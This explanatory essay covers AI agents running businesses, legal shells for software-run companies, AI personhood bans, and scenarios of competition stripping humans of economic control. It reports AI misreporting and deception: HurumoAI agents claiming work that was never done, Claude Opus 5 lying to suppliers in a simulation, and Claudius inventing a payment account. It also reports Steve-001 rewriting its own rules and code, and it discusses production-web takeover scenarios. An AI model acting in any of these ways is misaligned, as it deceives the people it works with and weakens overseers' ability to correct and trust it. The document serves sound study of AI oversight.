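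A more important difference is that an algorithmic entity is harder to deter than a human owner, whom police can arrest and friends and relatives can shame. Copying also matters because the same program can run many companies in different places, whereas a court has grounds to treat companies as one if a single human owner controls them all. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of banning algorithmic entities. If an entity had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average. The chance that at least one survived would be about 65 per cent if the ten decisions were independent, and lower if governments imitated one another's laws.

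Bayern's own work supports LoPucki here. Bayern explains that a founder who stays on as sole member can rewrite the operating agreement or take the earnings at any time, so the software's position depends on the founder's goodwill. The shell mainly protects the software from its own founder. An ordinary business owner has little use for that protection, because she wants the profits and the power to change her mind. It is much more useful to someone like Sobol in *Daemon*, who expects to die and expects others to try to stop what he has started.

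Even then, the business would involve people, such as the lawyer on retainer and whoever fills the vending machines. They could refuse to work for the company, but none of them could change its aim.

### DAOs: what happened when people tried it

Decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, are the closest these ideas have come to a practical trial, because they keep their rules in code. People who hold a DAO's tokens usually vote on how to use its money. The most famous, The DAO, opened on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016 as an investment fund without managers and raised about $150 million.

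On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited a mistake in the fund's code. The program paid out a withdrawal before it reduced the investor's balance, so the attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly. The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $50 million. Some people argued that this was not theft, because the code was supposed to be the fund's only rulebook and had permitted the withdrawals.

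The rules also prevented the attacker from spending the money for several weeks. During that time, Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software that would move the money to a program from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the people who ran the network adopted it on 20 July. A minority refused to rewrite the ledger and kept using the old one, now known as Ethereum Classic.

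People overruled The DAO, but they had to change the system it ran on to do so. They could do that because the delay gave them time and the loss was large enough to concern the whole network. A small fund with the same mistake in its code would probably not have been rescued.

Courts have also treated DAOs as groups of people who can be sued. In 2023 a federal court in California let the victims of a theft go ahead with a claim against holders of voting tokens in the bZx DAO. It reasoned that people who run a business together for profit without registering a company may form a general partnership, and partners are personally liable for its debts. Another federal court in the state ruled that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a financial regulator, could sue bZx's successor, the Ooki DAO, as an unincorporated association. The court later ordered the DAO to pay about $640,000 and shut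 down its website. In 2024 a judge let a similar partnership claim go ahead against three large investors in the Lido DAO. None of these decisions followed a full trial, but they gave token holders a strong reason to register a company.

Since 2021, a Wyoming statute has let a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) register as an LLC, which limits its members' liability. The statute also requires that the DAO's programs can be updated, so a founder can't register rules that nobody can change. An LLC with no members would avoid the risk of a court treating its voters as partners, because it would have no voters. A person it harmed could still sue the company, and perhaps its founder.

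### Bans on AI personhood

Several states have ruled out legal rights for AI, beginning with Idaho in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports that the Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The statute denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment.

North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. That article lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor has signed it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also counts Tennessee as the fourth state to pass such a law, and reports that legislators in twelve states have introduced related bills since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in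 March 2026, and the bill had received another favourable report by late April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). An animal-rights group has challenged Utah's law in court.

Ohio's bill has moved more slowly. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the bill's sponsor wants to stop people from escaping blame by saying the AI did it.

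Besides addressing personhood, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, or in any similar role. The owner or user would be responsible for harm the system caused. Owners would also have to maintain proper oversight of any system whose outputs could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so could count as negligence.

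The table compares a plain ban like Idaho's with the Ohio bill, as their wording appears to apply to four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Plain personhood ban | Ohio's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Software owns a shop in its own name | Stops it | Stops it |
| A zero-member LLC follows software | Does not address it | Probably stops an Ohio LLC, but perhaps not one from another state |
| A human-owned company names software as its manager | Does not address it | Makes the appointment void |
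| A human manager approves whatever the software proposes | Does not address it | Allows it, subject to the duty of oversight |

A law that only bars software from being a legal person would not stop Bayern's method, because the method doesn't require software to be one. It also wouldn't affect the most common arrangement, in which a company with human owners lets software choose its products, prices, suppliers and staff. Human-owned companies are the legal employers at the AI-run shops of 2025 and 2026.

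The Ohio bill's duty of oversight comes closer to the real issue, but it doesn't specify what the human manager must understand or be able to overrule. A manager who signs every proposal without reading it might satisfy the rule on appointments and learn only after an accident that the supervision was inadequate. The bill's definition of an owner also includes companies, so the party responsible for the harm could be a firm with almost no assets. A victim could hold the parent company or others behind the firm liable by showing, for example, that they had deliberately underfunded it to avoid paying damages.

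Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The rule, which does not mention personhood, covers a company that leaves every decision to software, but it applies only after someone has suffered harm and sued.

### The A-corp: companies designed for AI managers

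*How to Count AIs*, a March 2026 paper by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, proposes giving AI systems companies to run so that the law can keep track of the systems. It begins with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can say who was behind the one that approved the arrangement.

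In such a case, a court would need to connect the act to a responsible human, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. To penalise an AI agent as well, it would need thick identity, a way to divide a changing set of copies into lasting units with consistent goals. Otherwise the penalty might fall on an agent that had nothing to do with the offence.

Some argue that holding humans liable will not be enough on its own, because even a careful owner cannot foresee or check every decision an agent makes. The law can hold an employer responsible for some of its employees' crimes, but it also punishes the employees, since they know best what they are planning.

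One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. It would have the legal powers of an ordinary company, but each of its legal acts would have to carry the company's unique digital certificate. The owners would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass narrower permissions to other agents. Only acts carrying the certificate would bind the company, and these could be traced to the owners, who would be liable for any resulting harm they could reasonably have prevented.

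The certificate provides thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on the AI managers' interests. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and would hold them through its A-corp. It would share control only with agents with the same goals, because any other agent might waste the assets or expose the company to a fine. A-corps that chose their agents badly would run out of money. The survivors would behave like single agents with stable aims, and the threat of damages would influence them as it influences ordinary companies.

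LoPucki maintains that nobody can deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, but he leaves open the possibility of deterring it from particular means of reaching them. The A-corp plan depends on that possibility. A program designed to sell as much kitchenware as possible will avoid fraud if the likely fine would reduce its sales by more than the fraud would add, but not if it predicts that the fraud will stay hidden or bring in enough to cover the fine. The plan also requires AI managers to judge the goals of other AI systems, which human researchers still cannot do reliably. And while competition eliminates badly run A-corps, their customers and neighbours would bear some of the losses.

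Arbel and colleagues accept that many users would avoid the scheme if it were voluntary, since anonymity protects them from lawsuits. They want the law to require it, and governments to enforce the requirement by withholding things AI systems need, such as access to American markets or computing power. They give the same answer to LoPucki's fear that companies would move to the most permissive state. They advise against using blockchains because an A-corp's owners are supposed to be publicly known.

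Human ownership would leave people with some control. An owner could pay out all the assets as dividends and close the company, even if its AI manager planned otherwise. But Arbel and colleagues expect that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead let the AI spend part of the company's money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. The owner would then have a financial reason not to interfere.

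They also consider the objection that A-corps would speed up the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, by letting AI systems accumulate much of the economy's wealth. They reply that AI will do a growing share of the work in any case, and that without A-corps the returns may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, perhaps as a basic income. People could also still vote to keep AI out of critical sectors or to limit how large an A-corp may grow.

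The comparison is fair, and a registered company is easier to tax than an anonymous swarm of agents. But the reply assumes that voters would keep their influence over governments while losing their importance to the economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken several checks on governments, and voters' economic importance is one of them. A government that drew most of its revenue from A-corps would have a strong reason to protect them, even against its voters' wishes.

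## How well do AI-run businesses work today?

An A-corp would need an AI manager that could at least keep a company solvent. Since 2025, several companies have let AI agents run real businesses to see how close they come to this. Most of these businesses have lost money and all have relied on people, though the agents now handle ordinary buying and selling much better than they did at first.

### Project Vend: a shop in an office lunchroom

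In early 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a small shop in its office with Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent in charge, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in part in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon's employees stocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

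Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. It once claimed to be a person and said it would wear a blue blazer to deliver goods. Anthropic could not explain that episode but thought that better tools and instructions would fix many of the other failures.

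For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a constant view of what it had paid for each item, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links so that it could collect money before ordering anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and by December 2025 it rarely lost money in a given week. A person still had to approve every purchase, and people delivered the goods and stepped in when the agents got into disputes with customers.

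Anthropic also tried to make Claudius more disciplined by giving it a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Requiring Claudius to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either helped more than the manager did.

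By then Claudius dealt competently with customers who acted in good faith, but people could still trick it. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters ran their own trial in the newspaper's offices. According to Futurism, the AI started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

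Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

### Andon Market and the Stockholm café

In April 2026 Andon opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card, and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock and opening hours, found painters online and instructed them by phone, and interviewed and selected two employees. It watches the shop through security cameras and takes customers' orders over an old-fashioned telephone.

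People signed the lease and obtained the permits. Andon is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay, so if Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon handle the wages. The company has promised that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, but it qualified the promise with "For now" (Fortune, 2026).

In the first month, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them for sale. It also failed to schedule employees, which closed the shop for three days. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* put the loss by then at $13,000. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, from the Ukrainian outlet bzh.life, cites Bloomberg for Luna's estimate that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, half of which goes to rent.

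Later figures for the losses conflict. Reports in August put the loss at $62,000 after about four months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who wrote in September that the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, which would be a loss of $40,000. Both could be right if Andon pays some costs, such as part of the rent, outside Luna's budget. The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that sales lagged far behind the cost of running the AI model.

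A clerk at the shop told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna kept asking him to remove an electrical cover that it mistook for a coaster. He sometimes ignored its requests to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off.

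Luna was too flexible with one of his colleagues, who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training but went no further. Andon's staff eventually asked it to search its records for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out in August 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) quotes Andon co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying that a human boss would have acted much sooner. One dismissal is not enough to show that AI managers are generally lenient, but Luna's patience resembles Claudius's tendency to give discounts too readily.

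Andon also runs a café in Stockholm, with an agent called Mona in charge. Mona advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Distill Intelligence reports that the café's sales reached 44,000 Swedish kronor (less than $5,000) and that Mona accepted a loss on one event in return for publicity.

In September 2026 Andon opened Pion to a limited number of outside users. The vending machines, the shop, the café and several radio stations already ran on this platform. A user sets a general direction, and one agent supervises the others and reports back. The Russian article *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reports that the projects on Pion were still losing money. For the vending machines, this contradicts Anthropic's results less than it seems to, because a shop can earn a margin on every can it sells and still lose money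 after paying for the AI model and the wages of the people who restock it.

### Simulated vending machines

Real shops are slow to study and no two are alike, so researchers also test agents in simulated businesses, where they can test every model under the same conditions. Andon's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, published the first version of their test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), before the office shop opened. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, and told a helper agent to load the missing goods. After about 18 simulated days it declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the agent sent an emergency email about unauthorised charges.

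The second version runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is its average bank balance at the end of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But newer models do not always do better. Distill Intelligence reports that Claude Fable 5 underperformed.

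In July 2026 Andon had three models compete in the same simulated market. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Claude Opus 5 made a record profit of $11,182, partly by lying to suppliers and breaking price agreements with its rivals. That is less than a fifth of the profit estimated for a human seller, though the estimate is for a market without AI rivals.

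Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, published a harder test in October 2026. One agent manages 20 vending machines in factories, offices, housing blocks and other places for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It chooses among 1,372 products and fills the machines from a shared warehouse. The simulated customers follow the sales records of a real company with 99 machines. The score is the agent's net assets at the end:

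NA = B + Σ cₖhₖ

Here B is cash, hₖ is the number of unexpired units of product k, and cₖ is what one unit cost. Buying stock leaves the score unchanged at first because the goods replace the cash. The agent gains only if it sells the goods for more than the combined cost of the goods, rent and deliveries, and it loses their full value if they expire.

The task is difficult because sending someone to a machine costs 35 yuan per visit. Fuller machines attract more customers, so frequent visits raise sales. But one round of all 20 machines costs 700 yuan, and the starting cash would pay for only 57 rounds. An agent also has to order three days ahead without knowing what people at each site want to buy.

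Shi and colleagues compared five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with a conventional program that restocks according to fixed rules. Four of the five earned less than the program. They had trouble matching orders to demand and turning what they had learned into better rules. Improving a single measure often did not raise the final result because extra stock and visits used up the gains.

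### Steve-001: three acquired businesses

Skyfall AI, a start-up founded by the team behind the AI laboratory Maluuba, also began with a simulation. In *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*, Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to run a theme park on a 20-by-20 grid. The manager takes one action each morning, such as building a ride or hiring a mechanic, and tries to maximise the park's value after 50 or 100 days. Human experts did 11.4 times as well as the AI systems in the easy version and 15.3 times as well in the longer one, which also required planning research. Models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned little even with 100 days of practice.

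A year later, on 9 November 2026, Skyfall launched Steve-001, a network of AI agents that runs small online businesses. Steve includes a program that models how customers, revenue and costs affect one another. It uses this model to simulate an action before taking it, then compares the result with the forecast and corrects the model. This is meant to give Steve the foresight that the theme-park managers lacked.

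Skyfall AI bought three businesses for Steve to run. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue rose by 127.7 per cent at the first business, while the second's was still about 3 per cent below its level at purchase. Skyfall had added the third only a week earlier. The company describes the second business as a success because its revenue had been falling for five years and has stabilised.

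The first result is the best that any of these trials has produced, but it is hard to interpret. The growth covers a quarter, while Steve had run the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before it took over. Skyfall's announcement does not state the profit or the revenue in dollars. Growth of 127.7 per cent could mean going from $1,000 to $2,277 a month, or from $100,000 to $227,700, which would be a much greater achievement. Revenue can also rise because the owner spends more on advertising.

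In one of Steve's failures, a growth agent kept assigning a website update to an engineering agent, which kept handing it back. Neither took responsibility, and one of them lacked the access needed to make the change. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. People who pass work back and forth usually get tired of it or complain to someone, but software can continue indefinitely unless some part of the system is set up to detect the loop.

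Under the plans Skyfall announced in July, people would keep only the legal and regulatory duties, which PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) lists as signing the purchase documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes. In the launched version, the owner also sets the goals and decides which actions need approval. Before Steve acts, a separate component checks the type of decision, the cost and the effect on customers. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. An owner might, for example, allow refunds of up to $30 and ask to see larger ones.

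### One person and many agents

Skyfall looked for companies run by their owners or by a handful of staff. A founder of such a firm can already use agents for much of the work and still make the decisions. The journalist Evan Ratliff tried a more extreme version in 2025 with HurumoAI, a start-up in which AI agents held all the other jobs. The agents reported progress on work that nobody had done. The software saved these reports in the agents' memory, so the agents later treated them as company history. Ratliff could spot the false reports because he knew what the company had done. That is harder for an owner who relies on the agents for this information.

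There is little data on how many such firms exist. Carta, which keeps ownership records for start-ups, found that more than a third of new American start-ups on its platform in the first half of 2025 had a single founder, up from about a quarter in 2019. This is weak evidence that agents are replacing staff. A lone founder may soon hire employees, the figures don't show who uses agents or how much revenue the agents bring in, and the rise began before agents could do much useful work.

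### The model, the software or the business

An AI-run business can fail because the model makes poor decisions, because the software around the model lacks something it needs, or because nobody could have made the business profitable.

AutoVend gives the clearest evidence that the models are at fault. All five models used the same software and served the same simulated customers, and the rule-based program showed that the business was viable. One model avoided the shortfall, so the software did not make success impossible. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its errors because it was trained to be helpful and so treated customers as a kind friend would. Greater intelligence would not necessarily fix this, since a more intelligent model could still have the wrong priorities.

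Project Vend shows that tools and procedures can matter a lot, but not how much of the improvement they caused, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same months, while its employees were also growing tired of pestering Claudius for discounts. The forgotten attendance policy at Andon Market is more clearly a software problem. Luna found the policy as soon as somebody told it to look, so a program that brought up the staff rules before each shift might have solved it. HurumoAI needed the opposite remedy, a memory that rejected reports until someone had verified them. In Mini Amusement Parks, the standard agents could see only their last five actions and the corresponding states of the park, so some of their short-sightedness was due to the test's software.

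Andon Market might have struggled under a human manager too. It pays Cow Hollow rent and sells candles, board games and paperbacks, and buying a soft drink there involves a telephone call. Luna chose the goods, so it is partly to blame. But Backlund and Petersson chose the location, and they say they opened the shop to test AI, not to make a retail profit. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) calls the shop a marketing tool for Andon, in which case the publicity could justify the losses. A fair test of Luna would give a human manager the same lease and budget. Steve had an easier start because it took over businesses that already had customers.

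Comparisons with people are also unsettled. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues noted in 2025 that models were already beating the human result on the first Vending-Bench, but the human result came from one participant. The $63,000 figure for the second version is an estimate of what a strong strategy could earn, and an ordinary shopkeeper might earn far less.

The models have changed faster than the trials. Claudius went from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 within a year. Luna was running on Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, and two months later Shi and colleagues were testing Sonnet 5.5. Phase one of Project Vend is therefore a poor guide to whether a current agent would invent a bank account. AutoVend is a better guide to the remaining problems, which have more to do with managing many commitments over months than with handling a single sale.

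### Who was in control?

The table applies the four tests of control to the three main trials.

| | Set the aims? | Understand the conduct? | Overrule a decision? | Shut down at a bearable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase two | Yes, people wrote the instructions | Mostly, from the agents' messages | Yes, a person approved each purchase | Yes, the offices would lose a snack shop |
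| Andon Market | Yes | Mostly, since Andon monitors the agent's interactions | Yes, people review decisions about staff | Yes, apart from the rest of the lease |
| Steve-001 | Yes, the owner sets goals and permissions | Partly, from records of each decision, but Steve also rewrites its own code | Yes for large decisions, afterwards for small ones | Yes for now, if someone can take over |

In every trial, people still legally owned the business and could shut it down. Andon could close the shop at any time, and its staff would keep their guaranteed pay. So none of these businesses is a fully autonomous institution, even where the agent makes nearly all the daily decisions.

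This control also makes the agents look more capable than they are. People stopped the onion contract, told Claudius that it had no authority to hire a guard, and reminded Luna of its own policy. The financial results of these businesses therefore reflect human corrections as well as the agents' work. Without those corrections, the losses would probably have been larger.

But the trials are also unusually favourable to human control. Andon and Anthropic wanted to find mistakes, so they paid skilled people to read the logs of businesses that sold snacks and candles. An ordinary owner wants to save that money. Shutting down a business is easy when it loses money and few customers would miss it. Shutting down Steve's first business would be much harder for its owner if revenue kept doubling and nobody else knew how the software brought in the sales.

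Skyfall has set aside $2 million to buy five more start-ups, which it says will run completely autonomously on Steve. Their owner will still be able to decide which actions need approval. But after a year of approving every refund above $30, an owner has the same reason to raise that limit as the kitchenware owner had to remove her price band.

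## How could competition take decisions away from people?

An owner has even more reason to raise such a limit if a competitor has already raised its own. In two well-known scenarios, from 2016 and 2021, this pressure continues until people direct almost nothing in the economy, although no owner decides to give up control of it.

### The ascended economy

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the human race, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice.

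The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery designs, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change raises profits, so an ordinary board could approve it. Next, an algorithm-controlled investment fund becomes the owner. Finally, the mother is no longer the customer, because the company now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other companies. If this happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies that sold only to one another. The economy would keep growing, with new mines, railways and factories, but it would no longer serve people.

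Removing the customers is the hardest step to believe, and Alexander raises the objection himself: people invest because they want a return, and companies produce things because somebody wants to buy them. He answers with an imaginary pair of companies. One buys steel and sells mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and sells steel. They could go on trading even if nobody else wanted either product. Without steel from outside, they could grow only if each robot mined enough ore to make more steel than it contained. If a robot contains one tonne of steel and mines enough ore for 1.2 tonnes before it wears out, each generation of robots can be 20 per cent larger than the last. If it mines enough for less than a tonne, each generation is smaller.

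Alexander then argues against his own example. The first companies had to sell to people, and later companies could sell to the ones before them, so nobody would pay to create a closed loop. He also suspects that every chain of ownership ends with human shareholders. Bayern's two companies that own each other are a counterexample, but someone has to set them up deliberately.

The remaining possibility is that people lose control of decisions by accident. Alexander imagines a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the final customer, each slightly out of line with what the next one wants. If every layer preserved 99 per cent of the customer's wishes, only about 37 per cent would survive all hundred. His real-life example is a proposal for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would let traders exploit the time that light takes to cross the Atlantic. But errors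 don't have to accumulate, because a supplier that makes the wrong batteries loses its customer. The drift would continue only where buyers couldn't detect it or had no better supplier.

The first reader to reply objected that billions of people would still want things, and that the economy could change only as fast as people put AI in charge of it. Alexander expects the early years to go fairly well, and hopes that governments or charities might give every citizen some shares. He thinks the scenario is less likely than a superintelligent AI emerging suddenly from a laboratory, before anybody could build an economy around it.

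### The production web

Alexander says little about why people would fail to intervene while they still could. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, offers several reasons in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells several versions of a story about a "production web".

Version 1a starts with management. Technology companies turn a new algorithm into software that studies a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff and settle disputes. Companies in nearly every industry begin to replace managers with the software, sometimes including the chief executive, and companies that hold back fall behind their competitors.

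The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. They include materials, property, construction and utility companies, as well as manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers. Together they can meet all their own needs. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

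Customers get plenty of cheap goods. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because competition law requires evidence of harm to consumers, who seem to be doing very well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are heavily defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then no longer need to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

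In version 1b, software that writes code replaces engineers first. Some companies use it to write negotiating software, and the same network of trade develops. One company then builds software that decides what to produce next, so managers are the last to be replaced.

Unlike the slow banks in the earlier version, some banks in version 1c automate and keep up with the companies. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either relax theirs too or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

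Critch also tells a faster version, in which DAOs do in about two years what the companies do. They build free houses for around a billion people and give some homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. Three of the DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Critch notes the strong resemblance to "Autofac".

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

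The outcome stays the same because each version gives faster companies the same advantage. In 1a these companies get quick payments by abandoning the banks, and in 1c they get them because the banks automate. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever people, firms or machines carry out its steps.

His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. If you wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it might be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

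Critch thinks a control loop usually keeps such a process on course. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room gets cold, whether the cause is an open window or the weather. In the production web, competition corrects slowness because customers and investors move from slower companies to faster ones, whether a manager, an engineer or a bank causes the delay. A company that kept its managers out of principle would fall behind and might go bankrupt before it caught up.

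Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the idea, says it draws attention to roles and market structure. To understand why such a process fails people, he would first ask whether there are monopolies, whether unions exist and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators, and then ask what any particular firm might do. Critch wants two kinds of remedy. One is to give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and the other is to reduce the competitive pressure and create ways for companies to cooperate. He also thinks some robust processes could protect people, such as a market in which organisations compete to regulate AI well.

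The restaurant example makes changing course look easier than it would be, because friends can stop and talk, while competition law restricts what rival companies may agree to. Critch also wrote all three stories, so their shared ending doesn't prove that the process is robust. A later review of his post praises its central idea but objects that he assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against those that automate. The competitive pressure is real, but it may be much too weak to produce the ending Critch describes.

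### What if every AI serves its shareholders?

Paul Christiano, who did early work on training AI from human feedback, made a different objection in the discussion under Critch's post. AI researchers call a system aligned if it reliably tries to do what its users want. Christiano pointed out that an aligned firm would also automate, join the network and produce as efficiently as possible. He asked where such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition might force it to invest heavily, he argued, but that doesn't determine what the owners do with the proceeds. If the board were worried, an aligned chief executive would explain the situation to them. If drinking water ran short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity for their factories.

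In the story, the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which their makers tuned to produce good business results. Christiano thought this sounded like ordinary misalignment. If he is right, the remedy is to make each system do what its owner wants, and reducing competition matters much less.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagines an automated chief executive that at first meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less well. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but the only company to do so would fall behind its competitors, and the boards fail to reach an agreement. Small imperfections could also compound over many decisions, just as 0.9999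 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

Christiano answered that a system which keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the directors really want is a textbook case of misalignment. He also thought that looking after people would cost too little to determine the outcome of the competition. He estimated that an investor who saves 95 per cent of their income, when the average is 99 per cent, would lose half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is only about a third. Taxes usually move far more than that from people who save a lot to people who save little.

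Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. But he worried about the early years, when companies that pursue only growth could gain a series of advantages, each too small to alarm a regulator.

Another participant, Carl Shulman, doubted that governments would stand by. By his figures, China and the United States with its main allies together produced about two-fifths of the world's output and had a larger share of its AI industry. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill them, and that such a small number of governments could plausibly reach a deal. In personal estimates from 2021, Critch nevertheless put the chance of a race to the bottom that ended in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI system at about 3 per cent at most.

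Christiano's position holds only if AI systems report unwelcome facts about slow harms without being asked, owners listen, and checks still take little time or money as the systems become more capable. Critch's position holds only if checks slow a company so much that it loses its market, and boards and governments cannot agree to keep those checks in place.

Christiano is right about version 1a as Critch wrote it, because companies whose real aims nobody can read are not serving their shareholders. But Critch's account of the boardroom is more convincing than his story. The kitchenware owner removed her price band without any deception by the software, and a director with faster competitors would be under more pressure than she was. For a board that checks too little to end up with a company that destroys the drinking water, the AI systems would also need badly mistaken aims, or the shareholders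 would have to accept harm to other people. Another participant pointed out that shareholders can suffer too, since a company may raise its share price by poisoning the place where they live.

### How quickly could automated firms overtake the rest?

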